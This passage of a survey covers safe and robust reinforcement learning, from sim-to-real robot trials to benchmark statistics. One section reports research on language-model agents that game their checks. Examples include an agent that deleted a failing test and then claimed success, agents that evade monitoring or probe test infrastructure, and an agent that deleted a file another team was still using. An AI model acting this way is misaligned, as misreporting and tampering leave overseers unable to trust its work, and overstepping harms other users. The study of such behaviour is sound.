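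The comparison between policy and shield may not be entirely fair. Kwon and colleagues seem to have split the predictor's data by day rather than by patient. If so, the shield's predictor was trained on data from patients who were absent from the policies' training data.

### Changed physics

Two methods try to train a robot to handle changed physics and a cost limit together. RAMU, as Chen and colleagues describe it, uses experience from a single simulator. For each step, it generates several slightly different next states, estimates the future reward and cost from each, and gives more weight to the bad outcomes. If five possible next states have future costs of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the ordinary average is 4, but the average of the worst two is 6.5. RAMU uses a smoother weighting than this and applies it to reward and cost separately, since the next state that is worst for one may be harmless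 for the other.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses many simulators. It starts from a weakness of domain randomisation, which usually applies the cost limit to the average over all the simulators. A policy can meet the limit on average and still break it on a real robot that behaves like one of the worse simulators.

SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree:

1. At each step, it runs the same state and action through several simulators with different physics.
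2. It calculates the variance of each part of the predicted next state and adds these variances up.
3. It multiplies the sum by a constant λ and adds the result to the ordinary cost.
4. Any algorithm for constrained MDPs then trains on the increased cost.

If three simulators all predict that a slow step will tilt the robot by 3 degrees, the penalty is zero. If they predict tilts of 1, 4 and 7 degrees after a fast turn, the variance is 6, and multiplying it by λ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.6. The policy learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends on unmeasured physics. In an example with a four-legged robot, disagreement between the simulators rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped.

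As and colleagues prove that the real robot meets its limit if the penalty is at least as large as a term that depends on the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. That distance is unknown before the robot runs, so the algorithm uses the disagreement between the simulators' predictions instead. This works best when the real dynamics are close to those the simulators cover. If every simulator leaves out a loose cable, their predictions can all be wrong in the same way, and the penalty is zero where this happens. A large penalty can also leave no policy that meets the limit.

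SPiDR met the cost limits on two physical robots without any training on the hardware. It matched or exceeded the task performance of ordinary domain randomisation, which underestimated the real cost. These tests are better evidence than the theorem alone because the designers did not choose how the simulator differed from the real robots.

In a later simulated test, Chen and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on SPiDR, tasked a robot arm with opening a drawer by more than 30 centimetres. They varied friction, cabinet mass, motor settings, drawer resistance and command delay, one at a time and beyond the ranges used in training. A separate cost measured how far the arm strained against its joint limits, with a budget of 20 per episode.

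Ordinary domain randomisation and SPiDR both scored 99.6 per cent for success at opening the drawer. However, SPiDR kept 84 per cent of its episodes within the joint-limit budget, while domain randomisation kept none.

This result is weaker evidence for SPiDR's penalty than it appears. The settings listed for domain randomisation include no cost budget, so that agent was not trained to spare its joints and may have strained them just as badly under normal physics. Measuring the penalty's effect would require comparing SPiDR with domain randomisation plus an ordinary multiplier. The experiment does show that a policy can keep its skill under new physics without being safe. Even SPiDR exceeded the budget in about one episode in six.

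On a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of their 20-second episodes when commands arrived late. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, SPiDR in particular, did well on both measures in both tasks. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it trained under normal physics, while SPiDR trained under varied physics.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, one safe algorithm did better when its training included noise, so disturbance during training does not always make safe learning harder. This matches the benchmark's finding for PPO with noisy rewards, but a result for one safe algorithm is too little evidence to recommend adding noise in general.

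### How the three properties depend on one another

Xu and colleagues hypothesised that safety depends on robustness and generalisation. The attacks support the link to robustness, since agents that were almost entirely safe with accurate readings became dangerous when the readings were slightly false. Support for the link to generalisation is weaker, because each policy in the diabetes study trained on a single patient.

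A policy can be robust or generalise well without being safe. The drawer-opening policy kept its skill under new physics but overstrained its joints in every episode, and the smoothness penalty protected the ant's reward but not its safety. Designers therefore have to include the safety cost in robust training, as Liu and colleagues did, and measure it separately in every changed condition.

These experiments mostly change one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues falsified the readings but kept the dynamics the same. Kwon and colleagues changed the patient and used a noisy sensor, but did not deliberately falsify its readings. Neither group tested an agent that received falsified readings in an unfamiliar environment. SPiDR's penalty does not address that case either, because it measures how much the simulators disagree about physics and would not register a faulty sensor on which they all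 agree.

A shield may be especially vulnerable to such a combination, because it can depend on the same sensor as the policy it checks. Suppose a new patient's glucose is 65 mg/dL but the sensor reads 85. The reading is in the safe range, so the policy may recommend insulin. The shield starts its prediction from the same reading, which is 20 mg/dL too high, and may let the dose through.

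## Trials on physical machines and records of systems in use

A physical trial can reveal problems that the designers never thought of. In a simulator, a glucose sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high only if somebody programs the error. In a physical trial, objects slip in ways that the simulator's model of contact leaves out, commands arrive late, and joints wear, even if nobody anticipated these faults.

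However, engineers can usually run only a few such trials. If a robot completes ten without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A physical robot also differs from its simulator in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure.

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a robot hand that manipulates the cube using a policy trained entirely in simulation. The policy received one instruction at a time, either to rotate a face or to flip the whole cube, so it had to learn how to carry out the moves but not how to work out the solution.

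With ordinary domain randomisation, designers choose the range of each physical quantity by hand. *Automatic* domain randomisation (ADR) widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. From time to time, the algorithm picks one quantity, such as friction, and fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range. It draws the other quantities at random from their own ranges.
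3. It counts how many instructions the policy completes there, and averages the counts once it has enough of them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, it extends the range at that end by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it pulls the range in.

By the end of training on the cube, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams.

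The team first compared policies on an easier task, turning a block to a series of requested positions. Each trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes over 500 simulated trials and 10 physical ones.

| Policy | In simulation | On the physical hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
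| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first policy did slightly better than the second in the simulated test, but on the physical hand the second did about five times as well as the first. The simulated test used the same hand-chosen ranges as the first policy's training, so only that policy was tested on familiar conditions.

The team also reran a policy from an earlier study, where it had averaged 18.8 successes on the physical hand. This time it averaged 4.0. The team attributed the drop to changes in both the hand and the simulator since the first study, but did not separate their effects. Results from a physical machine can therefore stop being valid when the equipment changes.

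In the cube trials, the robot hand started with a solved cube and had to scramble it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up. The full sequence had 43 steps. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 per cent. The policy trained on manually chosen ranges did not complete half the sequence in any trial.

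These results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate the angles from camera images, the best policy reached the halfway point in two trials but never finished. Simulated results were also most misleading for vision. A vision network trained without randomised images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomised images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

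The team found evidence that the policy used its memory to adapt, much as RL² agents do. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later flips about 4. When the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flip again took longer. On the physical hand, the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably before it had identified how the cube behaved. It still made some correct moves when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, but the team did not count successes and failures in those tests.

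### The racing drone

Widening the ranges is one way to cope with unmeasured physics. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) instead measured their simulator's errors. They trained a drone called Swift in simulation, flew it around the real track, and recorded how its motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulated ones. They then added models of these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. The measured errors depend on the particular drone, sensors and track, so the method gives less reason to expect success on a different track.

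Swift raced three human champions and won 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. It also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Its 15 wins in 25 races are consistent with a true winning rate of between about 39 and 79 per cent, so the results show that Swift could compete with champions, but not that it would usually beat them.

The ten defeats are more informative about robustness. Swift collided with its opponent in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower in two. It had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time. Human pilots can slow down when they have a clear lead, which reduces the risk of a crash. Swift could not do this because it was rewarded for progress around the track, not for winning the race.

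Human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash. Its vision system relied on the track looking as it had during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make it fail. They suggest training the system in more varied conditions.

Conventional planning methods did as well as Swift or better when the dynamics were simple and the drone knew its exact position. Their performance collapsed when those conditions did not hold. This result supports using learned control for fast flight, although Swift used conventional algorithms to estimate its position.

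### Robot air hockey

Neither the hand nor the drone had to satisfy a formal safety limit. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that tested safety and robustness together. Teams programmed an industrial robot arm to play air hockey. They developed their systems in an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one with noisy observations, a puck that drifted in the airflow, moments when the system lost track of the puck, and an arm that behaved slightly differently. Teams could test their systems in the modified simulator once a day and download the data.

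The arm had to keep its joints within position and speed limits, and the mallet over the playing surface and within 2 centimetres of the right height. Each command had to be ready within 20 milliseconds. An entry received penalty points for every episode in which it broke a limit, and entries classed as "deployable" ranked above all others. The table shows four of the entries in the qualifying stage, with a weighted average of each entry's success rates at hitting, defending and controlling the puck.

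| Entry | Main approach | Success score | Penalty points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Imitating a conventional planner | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| Air-HocKIT | Reinforcement learning | 66.2 | 341 | Deployable |
| RL3_polimi | Reinforcement learning and tuned rules | 41.0 | 920 | Improvable |
| Organisers' safe baseline | Safe reinforcement learning | 27.8 | 33 | Deployable |

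RL3_polimi had the third-highest success score but ranked below every deployable entry. Another team had no penalty points but never scored a goal. An entry could stay safe by achieving very little, as in the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium.

The limit for "deployable" was lenient, at 500 penalty points in 1,000 episodes. Moving the mallet out of bounds added 3 points per episode, so an entry could do this in 166 episodes and still qualify. Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained with penalties for unsafe actions could meet the limits in familiar situations but might fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that used more conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of the arm's geometry, complied better with the limits.

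The organisers added the simulator's changes one at a time to see which mattered. Losing track of the puck and disturbing its motion did the most harm. Changing the arm had little effect because a conventional controller corrected the arm's movements as it went. Noise also had a limited effect because most teams filtered their observations. Small observation errors could severely reduce performance in simulated tests of a policy on its own, so a benchmark without a filter may overstate the danger from noise.

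The three best teams then played on physical robots, and two full games were recorded. Observing the table, computing a command and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, or two control steps. Because of this delay, a movement that had been reasonable in simulation could become unsafe. The organisers had to tune the systems by hand and add another safety layer. Every team played considerably worse than in simulation.

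Two games are too few to establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their modified simulator closely predicts physical results. The team that won in simulation also did best on the physical robots, so the simulator may predict which system is best more accurately than it predicts how well that system will play.

### Humanoid robots

The wear and damage that trials can cause are more obvious with a humanoid. In *ASAP*, He, Gao and colleagues (2025) taught one athletic movements using a method similar to Swift's. They recorded where the robot's real movements differed from the simulated ones, trained a model to correct the simulator, and trained the policy further in the corrected version. The movements overheated the motors, and two robots were damaged during the experiments, which limited how much data the team could collect. This is a safety problem as well as an expense, since an imperfect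 policy has to run on the hardware before the team can improve the simulator.

In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to get up after a fall. The policy first learned in simulation to get up in any way it could, with few restrictions on speed or force. It then learned a slower, smoother version that real motors could perform. The physical robot could get up from its front or its back on several kinds of ground, including slopes and snow.

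### Cooling plants and balloons

Robot trials usually last minutes. Controllers for buildings and balloons have run for much longer, with conventional safeguards around the learned policy.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. Energy savings were about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university's chiller plant and the second as a mixed-use commercial building.

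The learned policy recommended settings, such as temperatures, that the existing controllers then tried to maintain. It ruled out unsafe actions and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, but it occasionally explored where its predictions were uncertain. If no safe action remained, it handed control back to the building's ordinary operating rules. The savings are therefore results for the policy with its safeguards, and they do not show how it would behave without them.

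According to the survey, two field experiments do not amount to long-term deployment. Equipment that slowly gets dirty or wears out may cause problems that a short experiment misses. The survey also does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it found no public primary source showing that a reinforcement-learning controller ran the cooling.

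Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so they had to rise or sink to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. In *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller in simulation to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a target. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, the controller kept balloons within range 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Loon's previous controller, a difference of about 1.7 hours a day.

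A robust controller must handle winds that differ from the forecast, and comparing two controllers over the same period gives stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Being out of range a fifth of the time was also tolerable, because it interrupted a service but did not destroy the balloon. The *Balloon Learning Environment*, a simulator that Google researchers released later, includes separate overrides for altitude, pressure and battery power, where a mistake could end the flight. Alphabet announced the closure of Loon in January 2021, which prevented a longer record.

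### What the simulated suites predicted

Delay caused trouble on the air-hockey robots, which matches the results for the simulated hopper. RRLS and *Robust Gymnasium* did not cover delay, but Chen and colleagues added it to their own suite in 2026. The Rubik's cube team had randomised delay in 2019, so engineers working with hardware knew about the problem long before those suites appeared.

The air-hockey results are also consistent with evidence from simulations that an agent can respect a limit in training and break it elsewhere. Physical tests of SPiDR suggest that training across varied physics can help prevent this.

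Other physical failures have no close counterpart in the suites:

- **Recovery.** Episodes with the simulated hopper and walker normally end when the robot falls, so a policy earns nothing for learning to get up. Swift's human rivals could continue after a crash.
- **Heat and damage.** Standard simulated motors do not get hot or break. A movement that a humanoid can perform once may be impossible to repeat safely fifty times.
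- **Software faults.** Air-HocKIT combined several learned skills under a high-level policy. A faulty implementation of that policy incurred so many penalties that the team lost many games in the first round of the air-hockey tournament. After the team fixed it, Air-HocKIT lost only to the eventual winner.

Now that designers know about the first two, they could add them to a simulator. Software faults are harder to include because they arise when engineers assemble a whole system, whereas most suites test one policy through a standard interface.

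### Language models with a cost limit

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which now work as agents that write code and operate computers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

A single reward has to balance helpfulness against harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two by treating the problem as a constrained MDP. The prompt x is the state and the complete answer y is the action. One learned model supplies a reward R for helpfulness and another supplies a cost C for harm. Training then aims to

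maximise the average of R(x, y) subject to the average of C(x, y) ≤ κ

where κ is the cost limit. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of harm, as it does for simulated robots. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the paper's test prompts fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent.

The limit again applies to the average cost. In this method, a harmful answer has a positive cost and a harmless one a negative cost. If nine answers out of ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful. The cost is also a model's prediction, so harms that the model misses do not count.

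### Cheating by language-model agents

Agents that carry out long tasks can get a good score without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Google's models ranged from 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, through 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8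 Flash, the highest rate in the comparison.

These were staged tests, so the rates do not predict how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of misrepresenting success occurred in about 2 per cent of them, or about 170 sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring occurred in a similar share. Both rates are far below the worst staged results. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

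Whether cheating belongs under robustness, safety or generalisation depends on what the agent did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that covers three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A constrained MDP could treat this as a safety violation only if somebody had included other teams' files in the cost function.

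Tampering with a scorer is harder to place under robustness, safety or generalisation. Nothing has disturbed the agent's inputs, and the environment need not be new. If training rewards the score, an agent that raises it by tampering is doing what it is rewarded for. The fault is then in the reward, which work under all three headings takes as given.

Some of this behaviour becomes a question of safety when there is an explicit rule, because the agent then has a stated limit to break. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Much of the cheating therefore depended on what the instructions omitted, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest set. Some of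 the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. Each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions (1,518 runs in total), so some of those increases could be due to chance.

Cheating learned in one setting can generalise to others. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This resembles the case of the agent that ran past the moved coin, although that agent's reward was correct but ambiguous. A reward that can be earned by cheating is wrong from the start, and training on more varied tasks would not correct it if they all had the same loophole.

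## What benchmark scores can and cannot establish

Even when an agent does not cheat, its score can be misleading because it comes from a limited number of training runs, episodes and test conditions, and depends on how evaluators combine the results.

### Chance and tuning

Reinforcement learning starts from random network parameters and explores partly at random, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in the next. Researchers identify each run by its *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), the two groups' average learning curves seemed to come from different statistical distributions. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed, including its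 own, used five seeds or fewer, and some papers averaged only their best runs. The team's 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, warned that varied metrics and a lack of significance testing could make published results misleading.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of runs affects reported scores on a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller sets from those runs to see what a team with less computing power would have reported. They estimated that the median score across games, the usual summary, needs 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, but most published results came from three or five. One published comparison may have ranked two algorithms in the wrong order.

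Few teams have the resources for 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend a steadier summary, the *interquartile mean*. It is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across all runs and tasks. For example, if the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 9.3, the ordinary mean is 1.55, which is higher than seven of the eight, while the interquartile mean is 0.5.

They also recommend reporting an interval, calculated by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws thousands of new sets of runs from the existing ones, task by task and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary for each set. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. In their tests, the intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

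Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Procgen and found that many claimed improvements were only 50 to 70 per cent likely. This is the chance that the newer algorithm beats the older one on a randomly chosen game, by any margin, so at 50 per cent the two are equally likely to win.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference between two algorithms shrinks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each algorithm needs about

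n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning for language models, gives a σ of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then needs 16 runs per algorithm, and a gain of 2 points needs 99, which almost nobody runs.

Safety benchmarks have the same problem. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety suite that runs on graphics processors, which made it fast enough for the team to train eight algorithms on each of eight tasks with 20 random seeds. With two seeds, the 95 per cent interval extended about 90 per cent of the average score in either direction. Three seeds reduced this to 40 per cent and five to 22 per cent. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader could not have detected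 this from the interval alone.

Recent papers follow the advice unevenly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and bootstrap intervals, and *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses between 8 and 24 seeds, with intervals in all its main tables. *Robust Gymnasium* used three runs in its single-agent experiments, and Chen and colleagues used five. These examples do not show how common each practice is, but *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) still describes small numbers of seeds as common. That paper reports intervals calculated by multiplying the standard error by 1.96. With only five runs, the multiplier should be 2.78, which makes the interval 42 per cent wider.

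Large comparisons also need a correction for multiple testing, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good algorithms, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5 per cent level.

Running more seeds does not correct a comparison whose settings favour one algorithm. On a task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues reduced how much PPO's updates can change the policy. This raised the rewards of three safe algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and they overtook FOCOPS.

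### Failures too rare to appear

A test with no failures puts only a loose limit on the failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
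| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A delivery robot that fails once in 1,000 trips has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 test trips without a failure. If it then makes 1,000 trips a day, it will fail about once a day.

Running more episodes with the same policies also doesn't show whether the next training run will produce a safe one. With Chen and colleagues' five policies and 20 episodes per test, 100 safe episodes would be good evidence that those five policies are safe. But the algorithm could still produce a dangerous policy in up to 45 per cent of its training runs.

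*Accelerated testing* reduces the number of episodes needed by making dangerous conditions more common in the test than in ordinary use. The tester corrects for this by giving failures under those conditions less weight. If a condition has probability p in ordinary use and q in the test, each failure under it counts as p/q of a failure.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 crosses ice, and the robot falls on a fifth of the icy trips and on no others. Its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, so an ordinary test of 1,000 trips has an 82 per cent chance of showing no falls. If the tester instead puts ice on half of the 1,000 trips, the robot falls about 100 times. To correct for the extra ice, the tester counts each fall as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a fall. The estimate is then 0.2 falls per 1,000 trips, which matches the true rate. An ordinary test would need about 550,000 trips for the same precision.

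The correction relies on knowing how often ice occurs. If the true figure is one trip in 100, the robot falls ten times as often as the test suggests, and running more episodes makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. The simulated ice must also be as slippery as real ice, and the estimate omits any hazard that the simulator leaves out. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between modelling error and evaluation error. Testers cannot apply the same correction to an adversary's successes, because its choices usually have no known probability in ordinary use.

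### Changes that nobody tested

Even a precise failure rate applies only to the conditions tested. Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 studies by which of five factors in the agent-environment interaction each study changed. Seven studies changed the initial state, seven changed the dynamics and one changed the reward. None changed the observation mechanism or policy execution, and none changed more than two factors.

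Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies as illustrations, so the counts do not describe the whole field, where many adversarial experiments, for example, falsify an agent's observations. The result also depends on their definitions. They count a repainted background as a change in the initial state, even though the agent notices it only through its camera. Still, the mapping shows how narrow the evidence behind a claim of robustness can be.

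They then tested all five changes on the same task, in which an agent has to reach a goal on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles. Three algorithms learned for 250 episodes, after which the researchers changed one factor and let learning continue for another 150. They summarised each response in a *shift adaptation score* between 0 and 1:

score = √(B · E) / [1 + (T/H) · (1 − R) · (1 − E)]

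E is the success rate at the end, and B is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it. T is the time the agent takes to recover to a 90 per cent success rate, H is the length of the period after the change, and R is the improvement from the lowest point to the end. Slow recovery therefore lowers the score, but lowers it less if the agent ends up doing well.

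In one test, the researchers shifted the agent's view of the grid by one cell along both axes. The success rate of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, averaged 96 per cent just before the change and 44 per cent afterwards. It fell as low as 17 per cent and finished at 61 per cent. Recovery took an average of 128 episodes, counting runs that never recovered as 150. B was 0.64, so the formula's numerator is about 0.63, its denominator is about 1.18, and the score is 0.53.

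The table gives the average scores over five runs.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| View of the grid | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Rounding of the network's outputs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Obstacles began to move | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Size of the rewards | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN has the highest average across the five changes, at 0.65, but the lowest score on two of them. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

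Two agents can also get almost the same score in different ways. PPO scored 0.733 after the change of view, and A2C scored 0.736 after the rounding. PPO's success rate fell to 54 per cent and then rose to 90 per cent, while A2C's never fell below 76 per cent and ended at 78 per cent. PPO would be the better choice if only final performance mattered, and A2C if every failure did serious harm.

The adjustment in B raises the score of an agent that did well before the change, so DQN's average of 44 per cent entered the formula as 64 per cent. As a result, if two agents perform equally well after a change, the one that lost more performance gets the higher score.

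Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect of each change separately, and the largest average drop was two percentage points. However, they measure success as an average over the previous 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can lower it by at most two points, even if performance has collapsed completely.

### The choice of measure

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, including tests in the driving simulator CARLA. SVEA and DrQ, two algorithms that learn from camera images, trained on a motorway and were then tested under three levels of changed weather and lighting, and on unfamiliar road layouts such as roundabouts and tunnels.

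| Measure of return | SVEA | DrQ | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal environment (approximate) | 90 | 38 | SVEA |
| Average of the four tests | 47 | 23 | SVEA |
| Average of the two worst tests | 13 | 19 | DrQ |
| Worst test | 3.3 | 16 | DrQ |

SVEA is the better choice for a car that stays on motorways in familiar weather. DrQ did better on new road layouts, although its return of 16 was still poor. The average score suits a user who expects to meet the four conditions equally often and can make up for a bad trip with a good one. The worst score can be used without knowing how likely each condition is, but it depends on a single condition and tends to fall as a suite adds more tests. A tail score, such as the average of the two worst tests, is a form of conditional value at risk and is less sensitive to any single result than the worst score.

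Measuring robustness by the percentage of performance lost can make a weak agent look better than it is. In RL-ViGen's tests with a robot hand, an agent called VRL3 failed every attempt after both mild and severe colour changes. Its success rate was already zero after the mild change, so it could not fall further after the severe one.

The interquartile mean is also a poor measure of safety, because it drops the bottom quarter of the scores. In the earlier example, if the two lowest scores fell from 0.1 and 0.2 to −50, the interquartile mean would still be 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues offer two measures that include the worst runs. The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall below a target score, and a *score distribution* shows what share of runs exceeded each possible score.

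### How far newer suites have improved

In 2022, Xu and colleagues named three limits of the benchmarks then available. The tasks were simple and far from real conditions, their creators fixed the settings in advance, and random sampling rarely produced a critical event.

Newer suites have made the most progress on the first limit. *RobustRLlib* includes a humanoid, a two-armed robot, delays and several simultaneous faults, although Chen and colleagues' own comparison shows that RWRL, a suite from 2020, already tested delays and combined faults. Harder tasks are not necessarily more realistic. In CRAX, no algorithm learned a useful policy from camera images on five of the eight tasks, but those tasks are still simulated.

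Users can now change more benchmark settings, but the defaults still shape most results. CRAX lets researchers adjust the cost limit, yet its main comparison uses the usual value of 25. On two tasks at the easiest level, even plain PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within that limit, so a safe algorithm's passing there does not show that it can respect a constraint.

The third limit has changed least. *RobustRLlib* includes many severe conditions, but their fixed weights do not reflect how often they occur, so its averages cannot be read as real failure rates. Tomilin and colleagues test each policy for 128 episodes and judge it by average cost. Even if none of those episodes included a violation, the policy's true violation rate could be 2.3 per cent.

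Faster simulators could help detect rare events. CRAX reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks. At that speed, it could run three million 1,000-step episodes in about 50 minutes, enough to detect failures that occur once in a million episodes. The result would still apply only to the simulated robot.

### The case for standard suites

Shared benchmark suites make scores from different papers easier to compare and let researchers check old claims. Agarwal and colleagues could re-examine published improvements because many teams had used the same games and some supplied their individual runs.

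A broad suite can also show trade-offs that a single task would not show. Across CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, PPO with a multiplier met the cost limit in 96 per cent but had the highest reward among safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, met the limit in only 71 per cent but had the highest reward among safe policies in eight.

Benchmark suites are most useful for ruling algorithms out because, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* argues, an algorithm that is unsafe in an easy test is unlikely to be safe in a harder one. Engineers can also repeat simulated tests whenever they change the policy, which is seldom practical with physical trials.
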